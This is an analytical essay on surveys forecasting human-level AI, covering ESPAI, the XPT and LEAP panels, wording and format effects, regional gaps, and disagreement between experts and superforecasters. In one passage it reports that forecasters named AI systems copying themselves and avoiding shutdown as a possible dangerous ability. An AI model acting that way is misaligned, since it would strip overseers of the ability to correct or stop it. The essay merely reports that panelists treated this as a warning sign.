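Views on danger do show some differences by career stage. Of all the 2023 respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance that the long-run effects of HLMI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", compared with 48% of those with 20 or more years in their field. Academics and industry researchers both gave a median 5% chance of human extinction from AI. These figures don't show when respondents expect HLMI to arrive, since someone who expects it soon may still think it will be safe.

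### Familiarity with arguments and doubts about methods

Researchers with the same job and the same number of citations may have come across different arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI professionals which AI safety ideas they knew and how they responded to common arguments on the subject. Their answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a tool people can control and the other as an agent they may not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas.

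These results are about risk, so they don't show that people who know the arguments expect AGI sooner. They also don't show that learning the arguments makes people worried, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The same problem affects ESPAI's 2023 answers, in which respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median 9% chance of extinction, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. Grace and colleagues point out that concern may have led people to think about the subject.

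Doubts about current methods are more closely related to timeline estimates. For its 2025 panel report on the future of AI research, AAAI surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. About three-quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question left room for new methods, so these answers don't imply that AGI is far away. A researcher who thinks present systems lack some essential ingredient might expect someone to find it within five years, or within fifty.

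A survey would have to ask the same people about scaling and about HLMI dates to show whether this doubt separates early forecasters from late ones. If those who doubted scaling gave dates 20 years later than the rest, the disagreement about dates would largely be about methods, and evidence about scaling could help resolve it. The AAAI answers also predate most of the progress of 2025 and 2026. In October 2026, Todd judged that the main drivers he had identified in early 2025, including larger training runs and more computing power at the time of use, had all kept working. Some of the doubters may have changed their minds since the survey.

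Researchers may not know how much they disagree with one another. In 2023, ESPAI asked 671 people how much their view of when HLMI would exist differed from a typical AI researcher's. Only 10% said "a lot" and 44% said "not much", even though individual forecasts ranged from a few years to never.

### Where researchers took their first degree

By far the largest difference inside the field is geographical. The 2016 round grouped respondents by the region of their undergraduate university. The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years (by 2046) for those who had studied in Asia and within 74 years (by 2090) for those who had studied in North America. For the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 years for China and 76 years for the United States.

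That 44-year gap is twice the one Walsh found between AI researchers and the readers of a news site. It comes from a single survey of people who had published at the same two conferences, so differences in the question or the date cannot explain it. The survey's overall figure of 2061 was an average over a particular mix of nationalities. A panel of equally qualified machine learning researchers could have reported a date in the 2090s if drawn only from American universities, or in the 2040s if drawn only from Chinese ones.

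In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. In 2023 the Asian-educated group, which made up 39% of respondents whose region was known, gave a date 11 years earlier than all the others combined. The gap may have narrowed since 2016, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 2023 comparison group included people educated in Europe and elsewhere as well as in North America. People educated in Asia were slightly less likely to reply, so the pooled date is probably a little later than it would be if everyone had answered.

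A growing share of Asian-educated authors could make the field's median estimate earlier even if nobody changed their mind, but it can't explain much of the drop between 2022 and 2023. If the gap between Asian-educated respondents and the rest was also about 11 years in 2022, even going from no Asian-educated respondents to all of them being Asian-educated would have moved the median by about 11 years, less than the actual 13.

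It is much harder to say why the gap exists. Career stage probably doesn't explain it, since seniority and citations don't predict dates. The remaining explanations are different information, different readings of the question, and culture, meaning habits of answering or attitudes to technology that people acquire where they grow up. Respondents in the 2016 round also estimated when machines would be able to take over particular jobs, and their answers offer some clues. The table gives the median wait in years by region of first degree.

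| Job | North America | Europe | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.6 | 13.2 | 10.2 |
| Retail salesperson | 20.2 | 18.8 | 10.0 |
| Surgeon | 41.0 | 46.4 | 31.4 |
| AI researcher | 123.6 | 80.0 | 109.0 |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 168.6 | 130.8 | 104.2 |

Respondents educated in Asia predicted the same wait as the North Americans for the automation of truck driving, but half the wait for retail sales. The Europeans gave the earliest date for AI researcher, the one job all the respondents knew at first hand. These results are weak evidence against the explanation that people educated in Asia simply tend to give smaller numbers, which should shorten their waits by about the same proportion for every job. The evidence is weak because there were only 97 FAOL answers that year, so each regional figure probably rests on a few dozen people at most.

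General optimism about AI doesn't explain the difference very well either. In 2023, respondents educated in Asia gave a higher median chance of an "extremely good" outcome from HLMI than North Americans did, 15% against 10%. But their median was also higher on the separate questions about extinction, 10% against 5%, and people who were just more enthusiastic about technology should have given a lower figure there. The answers are more consistent with respondents expecting AI to be more powerful, for good or ill, or being readier to give high probabilities to dramatic events.

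That last possibility could be tested by comparing answers to ESPAI's two question formats, which are assigned at random. In the fixed-years format, people who tend to give high probabilities will appear to expect HLMI early. The tendency has much less effect in the fixed-probabilities format, where people only name years. A regional gap that was wide in the fixed-years format and narrow in the other would therefore point to a difference in how people answer rather than a real difference in expectations.

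A misreading of one definition can't explain the whole gap, because the gap appears for both HLMI and FAOL, which ESPAI words differently. Both definitions also require machines to be cheaper than human workers. Respondents who had a low-wage country in mind would expect machines to take longer to undercut workers there, which would make dates from much of Asia later rather than earlier. Respondents may still have differed in subtler ways, such as how literally they took the word "every" in a questionnaire written in English.

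Differences in information are also hard to rule out as an explanation. Respondents may follow news, companies and colleagues in their home countries, where they could see faster adoption of AI or hear more confident predictions. They do have access to much the same research, since they all publish at the same venues and the 2017 paper notes that many of those educated in Asia now study or work elsewhere. It would help to compare Asian-educated researchers who moved to North America with those who stayed in Asia. If the movers' predicted dates were close to those of their new colleagues, current surroundings would probably matter more than upbringing, although people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to move.

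## Experiments that change only the wording

Survey organisers can test the effect of wording by randomly assigning people to different versions of a question. AI Impacts did this with its main question about human-level AI, and in 2023 the median answers to the two versions were 69 years apart. The cause of the regional gap in ESPAI remains uncertain because nobody can randomly assign researchers to grow up in Asia or North America.

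Random assignment should give both groups about the same mix of people, even in traits nobody recorded, and large samples keep chance differences small. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about all tasks (HLMI) and 774 answered the one about all occupations (FAOL). If half of all respondents held some opinion, the shares holding it in two groups of these sizes would differ by more than about four percentage points only one time in 20. A much bigger difference between the groups' answers must come from what they were shown, unless one version made many more people give up.

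### Every task or every occupation

HLMI requires machines to do "every task" better and more cheaply than people, while FAOL requires that "all occupations are fully automatable" by the same standard. Both versions excluded work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation better and more cheaply, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, pointed out that respondents had instead put FAOL later than HLMI.

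When one event guarantees another, the second must be at least as likely as the first by any date. The 2023 forecasts break this rule. The pooled forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but in Adamczewski's reconstruction of the published curves, FAOL didn't reach 20% until 2051.

The same thing happened in the earlier rounds, where the two median years were about 75 years apart in 2016 and 104 years apart in 2022. The table shows the median answers before curve fitting, from Grace for 2016 and Adamczewski for 2023.

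| Question | Tasks, 2016 | Occupations, 2016 | Tasks, 2023 | Occupations, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 30% | not asked | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 3% | not asked | 10% |
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 | 20 | 70 |
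| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 200 | 50 | 100 |

These raw answers are a better guide to the size of the effect than the pooled dates. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years gave none for FAOL after 2073, when their median probability was still only 10%. The rest of each person's curve is extrapolated using a type of curve that always reaches 100% eventually. The pooled FAOL curve is also very flat, and doesn't reach 80% until 2843, so a small change in people's probabilities can move its median year by decades. The 69-year figure is therefore not very reliable, but the gap is real, because among people asked when the chance would reach 50%, the median wait was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations.

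The occupations wording also seems to divide people more. When Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that respondents' curves gave FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, he found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. The HLMI answers were also spread out but never formed two such clusters. An average of the FAOL curves therefore describes a view few respondents held.

### What could explain the gap

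The two versions differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation". People in the FAOL group first estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated, and estimated when that would happen. Finally, they answered the question about all occupations. Someone who has just said that one job will take 80 years to automate can't consistently say that all jobs will take 30. People in the HLMI group were not asked to think of a hard case first, and may have judged "every task" by the tasks that came to mind.

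Grace favoured this explanation in 2017, when she wrote that asking about specific jobs "massively changes" the forecasts. It is probably incomplete, because the dates were already late before respondents had to name the hardest job. In 2016, the median wait for the automation of AI researchers was between 80 and 124 years, depending on where respondents had studied, while the pooled wait for HLMI was 45 years. Considering even a single occupation seems to make people give late dates.

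Only the HLMI version told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". People in the FAOL group could allow for wars, pandemics or bans on AI research. But this would explain the gap only if they thought such a disruption was very likely. Suppose that HLMI and FAOL are the same event, and that people give a probability d to a disruption that delays it beyond 2051. The chance of FAOL by 2051 should then be at least (1 − d) × 50%. For that to be as low as 20%, d must be at least 60%. It is hard to believe that AI researchers on average think a disruption that severe is more likely than not by mid-century.

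Respondents may also have pictured different things. The phrase "full automation of labor" (FAOL) suggests a world in which people have stopped working, which would take much longer than building the machines. The survey told respondents not to think about adoption, but in their review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues still describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If specialists read the published definition this way, some respondents hurrying through a questionnaire probably did too.

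Or people may think of a task as something short and well specified, while an occupation includes deciding what needs doing and taking responsibility for the result. Grace's example is that a machine could do some "math research" without being able to replace a "math researcher". A third possibility is that "occupation" makes people think of physical work and "task" doesn't. This probably isn't the full explanation, because respondents in 2016 expected AI researchers, who work at desks, to keep their jobs decades longer than surgeons.

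Grace and colleagues say that they don't know what causes the gap. Their experiment shows that the differences matter in combination, but not how much each one contributes. To find out, they could vary three things independently: whether the question says "task" or "occupation", whether the preliminary questions appear, and whether the question assumes undisrupted science. Testing every combination would take eight versions of the question. With as many respondents as in 2023, each version would get about 310 replies, enough to detect effects close to the size of the gap.

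Until someone runs that experiment, we have no good reason to treat 2047 as the researchers' real view and dismiss 2116, but most people who cite the survey do. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for human-level AI, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates. He combined the two sets of answers into a single forecast, weighting them equally, which makes sense if they are two imperfect measurements of one belief. If respondents had two different events in mind, the combined date is not a forecast of either event.

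### Naming the years or naming the probabilities

AI Impacts also randomly assigned respondents to the fixed-years or the fixed-probabilities format. In the 2023 survey, the pooled forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2057 in the fixed-years group and 2040 in the fixed-probabilities group. This 17-year difference, which depends only on the format, is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023.

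The two wording effects add up. In 2023, researchers who named years for HLMI gave a median of 50 years for a 90% chance. Others drawn from the same list, who gave probabilities for FAOL, put the chance within 50 years at 10%.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in their 2019 survey of machine learning researchers. Respondents asked for years gave timelines 57% shorter than those asked for probabilities. When the analysis included only personal traits, people who had studied in Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those who had studied in North America. When it also included features of the survey, question format was the only significant predictor. The survey had fewer than 300 respondents, so this result doesn't rule out a regional difference, but it does show that the format mattered at least as much as any personal trait they measured.

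It is less clear why the format matters. One possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the numbers in a question. Someone with only a vague opinion who sees the options 10, 20 and 40 years may treat them as the normal range and give them modest probabilities, such as 10%, 30% and 50%. Their 50% point would then be 40 years only because that was the last option. If anchoring is the cause, offering 5, 10 and 20 years should produce earlier forecasts, and offering 20, 50 and 100 years should produce later ones.

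The fixed-probabilities format might also push sceptics towards early dates. Respondents have to say when the chance will reach 90%, which assumes that it will. Someone who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive can write 5% next to every year in the fixed-years format, but here has to invent a date. ESPAI respondents could, however, enter any number, and some entered enormous ones. The mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, although the median was 70.

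Scepticism of this kind can't explain the effect for milestones that almost everyone expects. More than a quarter of the fixed-years group said that machines would certainly be able to do the job of a retail salesperson within 50 years, yet the format still made a large difference. The median answer in the fixed-years group was a 50% chance within 20 years, while about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group thought the chance would reach 50% within that time.

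A simpler explanation is that many respondents have no probability curve in mind until someone asks for one. When asked how likely a machine is to do something remarkable within 10 years, they may start from "probably not" and write a low number. They may pick a round number of years that feels long, such as 20, when asked when it will become as likely as not. Both answers are reasonable first reactions, but they are inconsistent. Grace reports that the same pattern mostly appeared in earlier tests on workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, so it isn't unique to AI researchers.

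The effect doesn't always appear. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They assigned each person to one of the two formats. After fitting a curve to each person's answers, they found no significant difference between the formats' median forecasts (p = 0.88).

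This result counts against at least the simplest forms of two of the explanations. The fixed-years version offered 2024, 2034 and 2100. If people anchor on the years they see, a list that runs to the end of the century should have produced especially late dates. The fixed-probabilities version had no "never" option, which Dreksler and colleagues say may have made its forecasts too early. If the missing option were enough to cause the effect, the effect should have appeared here.

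The study is weak evidence that wording has no effect at all. Researchers in the fixed-years group gave median probabilities of 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. A straight line between those points crosses 50% in about 2071, while the other group's median year for a 50% chance was 2050. The true curve may rise quickly and then flatten, which would bring the two dates closer together, so this rough comparison doesn't overturn the formal test. The study also asked about machine feelings, and people may answer such questions differently from questions about machine abilities.

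Some answers about AI change little when the wording changes. AI Impacts reports that when it asked about human extinction or a similarly bad outcome in four ways in its 2023 survey, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance each time. The share who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%. That difference is noticeable, but much smaller than the one between a 2% and a 30% chance of human-level AI within 20 years.

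### A question about votes reported as a probability

Wording can also mislead the people who write up the results. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute gave members of its LEAP panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario.

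The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Two readers objected that the panelists had forecast a share of votes rather than a probability. For example, a candidate whom everyone expects to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability p. If it happens, she expects a share a of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, and if it doesn't, she expects a smaller share b to choose it anyway. Her best estimate of the share is:

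p × a + (1 − p) × b

An expert who thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, and expects shares of 77% if it happens and 17% if it doesn't, should answer 7.7% + 15.3% = 23%. An expert who thinks it has a 25% chance, and trusts the panel more, might expect shares of 80% and 4%. She should answer 20% + 3%, which is also 23%. The second expert thinks rapid progress is two and a half times as likely as the first does, but their answers don't show the difference.

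Even this assumes that panelists calculated the average of the possible shares, which is the best answer under the institute's scoring rule because the rule penalises the square of each error. If it had penalised the size of each error rather than its square, the two experts' best answers would have been 17% and 4%, the shares they expect in the more likely case. Few people work out the best answer in the middle of a long survey. One superforecaster on the panel later said that he had misdescribed the question himself, and others may have answered with their own probability of rapid progress.

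The phrase "best match" also meant that someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described would still have to choose it, because nothing slower was on the list. The slow scenario already included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. The average answer of 28% for slow progress therefore wasn't the chance of that scenario coming true, even setting aside the confusion about votes.

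The institute accepted both points and changed its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute also defended the design. It argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the votes, so it will be able to score the forecasts. Asking about the panel's verdict also lets the institute reward a stubborn forecaster for predicting what others will say, whatever he believes himself. The institute added that the question was one of many and that the report's main findings didn't depend on it.

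Those are good reasons to include a question about votes, but they don't justify making it the only question. One critic suggested first asking how probable each scenario is, and then what share of the panel would agree if it happened. The first answer would show what people believe, and the institute could later score the second.

The mistake matters most for comparisons between groups. Public participants gave rapid progress an average probability of 26%, and the original report presented this as the public thinking it more likely than the experts did. But the public may only have expected the panelists to be easily impressed, or more of them than of the experts may have misread the question. Although everyone saw the same words, the comparison cleanly measures the difference between the groups only if both understood those words in the same way.

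### Comparing groups that answered different questions

Two groups with the same beliefs can appear to disagree by more than a decade because they were asked in different formats. If one group had answered ESPAI's HLMI question in 2023 in the fixed-years format and the other in the fixed-probabilities format, their reported median years would have been about 2057 and 2040. A reader who didn't know about the formats might conclude that the second group knew something the first didn't. This 17-year gap is about three-quarters the size of the 22-year gap Walsh found between AI researchers and readers of a news site who answered the same question.

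Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey of the American public produced a median year of 2026, while the ESPAI figure they compared it with was 2061. The public survey used only fixed years, the format that usually makes forecasts later, whereas the ESPAI figure combined both formats. The difference in format therefore can't explain why the public's date was so much earlier, and it may have narrowed the gap. This assumes that the format affects the public and researchers in the same direction, as the Mechanical Turk tests suggest.

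It would be much riskier to correct for the format with a fixed number, such as by halving every wait from a fixed-years survey. The effect roughly halved waits in two surveys of machine learning researchers, but it wasn't detectable in the survey about subjective experience. None of these studies measured it among superforecasters or company leaders. People who forecast regularly may be more consistent across formats, in which case the correction would create a difference between groups instead of removing one.

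The choice of question can also change how large a real difference between groups looks. In the 2016 round of ESPAI, respondents educated in North America predicted a wait for HLMI about 2.5 times as long as those educated in Asia did. For FAOL, the ratio was only about 1.6, although the gap in years was wider.

Some question formats can produce identical dates from groups that disagree about how likely AGI is. For its 2026 question about AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that it would happen and, separately, for a year if it did. Two groups could both answer 2050 for the year while one gives AGI a 95% chance of happening this century and the other 60%. In ESPAI's format, which has no separate question for doubt, the second group's median year would be decades later if its probabilities rose slowly after 2050.

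The safest way to compare groups is to randomly assign each group's members to different versions of the question, then compare the groups within each version. If superforecasters gave later dates than AI researchers for both tasks and occupations, and in both formats, it would be hard to attribute the difference to any one choice of words. If the order of the groups changed between versions, that would show that the groups understand the questions differently, and reporting a single gap would be misleading.

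## Panels that put the same questions to AI experts and superforecasters

Two projects, both run by the Forecasting Research Institute, have asked AI experts and superforecasters the same questions about AGI. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, superforecasters' probability of AGI by 2050 was less than half that of experts. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the superforecasters' median date was three years earlier than the experts'. Wording can't explain the gap within either project, but the question and the experts both changed between projects, so the shift in how the two groups compare could have several causes.

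### What the title of superforecaster certifies

The title "superforecaster" comes from a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Several research groups forecast the same events, from a few weeks to several months ahead, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021). The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. Each year the project gave the title to its most accurate 2% and put them in teams together for the next year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Other people have since earned the title on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

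The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities someone gave and what happened, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives a yes-or-no event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, while someone who answers 50% scores 0.5 either way. Confidence therefore improves a forecaster's score only when it is usually justified.

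Some forecasters in the top 2% in any year will have been lucky. But Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) cite evidence in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years, which luck alone wouldn't produce. Teamwork may have helped, since they worked with other superforecasters in the later years.

The superforecaster title is much weaker evidence of skill at forecasting AGI. Over a few months, a forecaster can do well by assuming that things will mostly stay as they are. If a situation has a 2% chance of changing in any quarter, "no change" will be right 98% of the time over one quarter, but only about 13% of the time over 25 years (0.98 to the power of 100). A good forecaster can do this calculation, but small errors in the 2% estimate matter far more over 25 years than over three months. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*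 acknowledges that nobody had evaluated superforecasters over such long periods. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI experts are no better off in this respect.

### The 2022 tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were split about evenly between superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI. A recruitment call on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, said that superforecasters and subject experts would work in teams and write explanations meant to persuade others. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, and many of its members work on AI risk.

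Over four stages, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for many decades, so the organisers also paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurate predictions of what other participants would forecast.

One question asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2012–13 survey of four groups, would say that AGI exists. This gives the question a definite answer but leaves the definition of AGI to his judgement. Another question asked when a single "advanced AI" system would meet four tests: passing a two-hour Turing test with interviewers trying to catch it out, answering questions across many expert fields, solving job-interview programming problems, and learning a difficult Atari game within 100 hours of play. The table shows the median answers, which Hadshar reported with the Forecasting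 Research Institute.

| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Median year for advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |

The groups disagreed much more about 2050 than about 2100. Most people in both groups expected Bostrom to affirm this century that AGI exists, but the superforecasters put more of the probability after 2050 than the experts did.

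Few people answered these questions. The Bostrom question drew at most 32 superforecasters and 15 experts. Only five of those experts specialised in AI, so their median is one person's answer. Even so, the experts as a whole, most of whom worked on other threats, gave almost the same chance by 2050 as the AI specialists. Technical knowledge of AI may explain less of the gap between experts and superforecasters than something else the experts had in common.

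The experts may have shared a social circle. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted the tournament report's finding that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People in that movement had been discussing early AGI for years, so learning is as hard to separate from self-selection here as it is among AGI specialists.

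A survey run after the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, defined AGI more strictly, as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation of the world. The median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13% among 78 superforecasters and 25% among 59 experts. Both groups thought this less likely by 2070 than Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050, despite the extra 20 years. The stricter definition is probably the main reason, but the later survey also included many people who had not answered the Bostrom question, and it did not reward accuracy.

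Experts gave about twice the superforecasters' probability in both cases. They gave about four times the superforecasters' probability (16% against 3.8%) for a third milestone, a year before 2070 in which the world economy grows by more than 15%.

Skill at forecasting doesn't by itself lead to late dates. In January 2023 the forecasting team Samotsvety gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050, according to Hadshar. The team used a different definition, based on a demanding Turing test, and answered after ChatGPT came out. But those differences would need to have a large effect to explain why one set of proven forecasters gave 31% by 2030 and another gave 1%.

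### Why months of argument changed few minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. If the groups had disagreed because each knew things the other didn't, the discussion should have brought them closer. The finding concerns the chance of catastrophe and extinction, so it doesn't directly show what happened to AGI dates, but AI was the threat on which the groups disagreed most.

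Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially on questions about the distant future, where they would not soon be proven wrong. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Some participants had more mundane explanations, which suggest that a better discussion might have changed more minds. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one said he had waited over a week for replies and had forgotten his own reasoning by the time they came. He described his teammates as about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

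*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

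The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments had little to do with the concerned group's small drop. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could summarise the other side's case well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain why they still disagreed.

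The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups' forecasts closer together. The best candidate they found was evaluators discovering that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning whether this had happened would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap.

Evidence can be important to two people and still not be expected to narrow their disagreement, if they agree on how likely it is to appear. Suppose a concerned person gives catastrophe a 25% chance and a sceptic gives it 1%, and both think some warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. If it appears, they will move to 40% and 3%. For their current views to be consistent, they must move to 21.25% and 0.5% if it doesn't. The gap between them would be 37 points if the sign appears and 20.75 if it doesn't. Weighted by the probability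 of each outcome, the average gap is 24 points, the same as it is now.

So missing information explains little of this disagreement, at least information that people can share in two months or expect to see by 2030. The institute found deeper differences in outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

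These differences had surprisingly little effect on forecasts of one AGI-like milestone. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Some sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that would continue to need people, and some thought AI would need strong physical abilities too.

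The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed about risk, so the gap between them doesn't show how far apart typical experts and superforecasters are. Theoretical arguments seldom moved the sceptics, but they said they would change their minds if they saw AI systems demonstrate dangerous abilities.

### How LEAP chose its experts

LEAP began in June 2025 and surveys its members about once a month. Murphy and colleagues wanted the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, so they recruited well beyond the conference authors ESPAI surveys. At launch the panel had 339 experts in four categories.

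| Category | Experts | Main ways of finding them | Who they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | Citation counts, top-rated conference papers | 41 are professors |
| AI industry staff | 76 | Work on leading models, jobs at well-funded AI companies | 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | Citation counts, an existing panel of economists, conferences on AI | 54 are professors |
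| Policy researchers | 119 | Staff lists of institutions that work on AI policy | Many work at think tanks such as Brookings and RAND |

The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters earn $1,000, plus prizes for accuracy. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, twice as long as the median expert.

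Murphy and colleagues weight the experts' answers so that the panel resembles their original list of invitees in traits such as age, experience and employer. People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of respondents but only 14% of the list, while staff of top AI labs made up 8% of respondents and 18% of the list. The weights correct most of this imbalance and hardly change the main results. They also give the four categories of expert equal weight, so economists count for a quarter of "the LEAP experts". An organiser who thought economists less relevant to AGI could reasonably have given them less weight.

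### Half of the variation is within each person

Experts on the panel disagree with one another, and each of them is also unsure. To compare the two, Murphy and colleagues combined everyone's forecasts into one distribution and split its variance, a standard measure of spread, into two parts:

total variance = average variance of each person's forecast + variance of people's mean forecasts

Suppose half the panel expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours in 2030, the other half expects 30%, and each person's forecast has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance of each person's forecast is 10², or 100. The two groups' means are each 10 points from the overall mean of 20%, so the variance between people is also 100. Uncertainty and disagreement therefore each account for half of the total variance.

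Across all the questions in LEAP's first three surveys that let people express a range, 49% of the variance came from individuals' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. Someone who knew which expert to trust would therefore still face about half of the variance. These surveys came before LEAP's AGI question, so the split for AGI dates could be different.

Profession explains very little of the disagreement between people. Murphy and colleagues describe the differences between computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers as small and rarely statistically significant. Of 408 pairwise comparisons between these groups, 32 were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about 20. This counts against the common idea that economists are sceptical and company staff enthusiastic.

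These comparisons don't rule out moderate differences, because with around 70 people in each group they will usually miss any difference smaller than about a third of a standard deviation. The industry category is also broader than it sounds, since only about a quarter of its members work at the five leading companies. The comparisons mostly covered measurable things such as test scores, investment and the use of AI at work. For AGI, the institute's summary gives one median for all the experts and no separate dates for the four professions.

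### The AGI question of spring 2026

LEAP asked about AGI in its eighth survey, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system can cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour, which is a looser limit than the one for ESPAI's HLMI, which has to be cheaper than people.

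The question resolves when more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that such a system exists, not when one first appears. Both groups gave a median probability of 80% that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, experts gave a median year of 2050 and superforecasters gave 2047.

This question is about probability, unlike LEAP's earlier scenario question, which was about a share of votes. But the event being forecast is still a vote. A panelist who thinks AGI will exist in 2035 but expects her colleagues to argue about it until 2040 should answer 2040. Her answer therefore depends on how easily she thinks they will be convinced. In the XPT, the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, so some panelists who expect AGI early may also expect a majority to agree with them too soon.

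Multiplying by the 80% removes the assumption that the panel will agree this century. An expert who gave all the median answers would put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 25%), 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 75%). A straight line between the last two points reaches 50% in about 2057, so the unconditional median year is about seven years later than the headline date. The same adjustment would also move the superforecasters' date later.

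These products are only approximate. For example, three panelists might put the chance of agreement this century at 95%, 80% and 60%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it happens this century, at 20%, 90% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' own overall chances of agreement by 2050 are 19%, 72% and 30%, with a median of 30%. Measuring this error in LEAP would require the individual answers.

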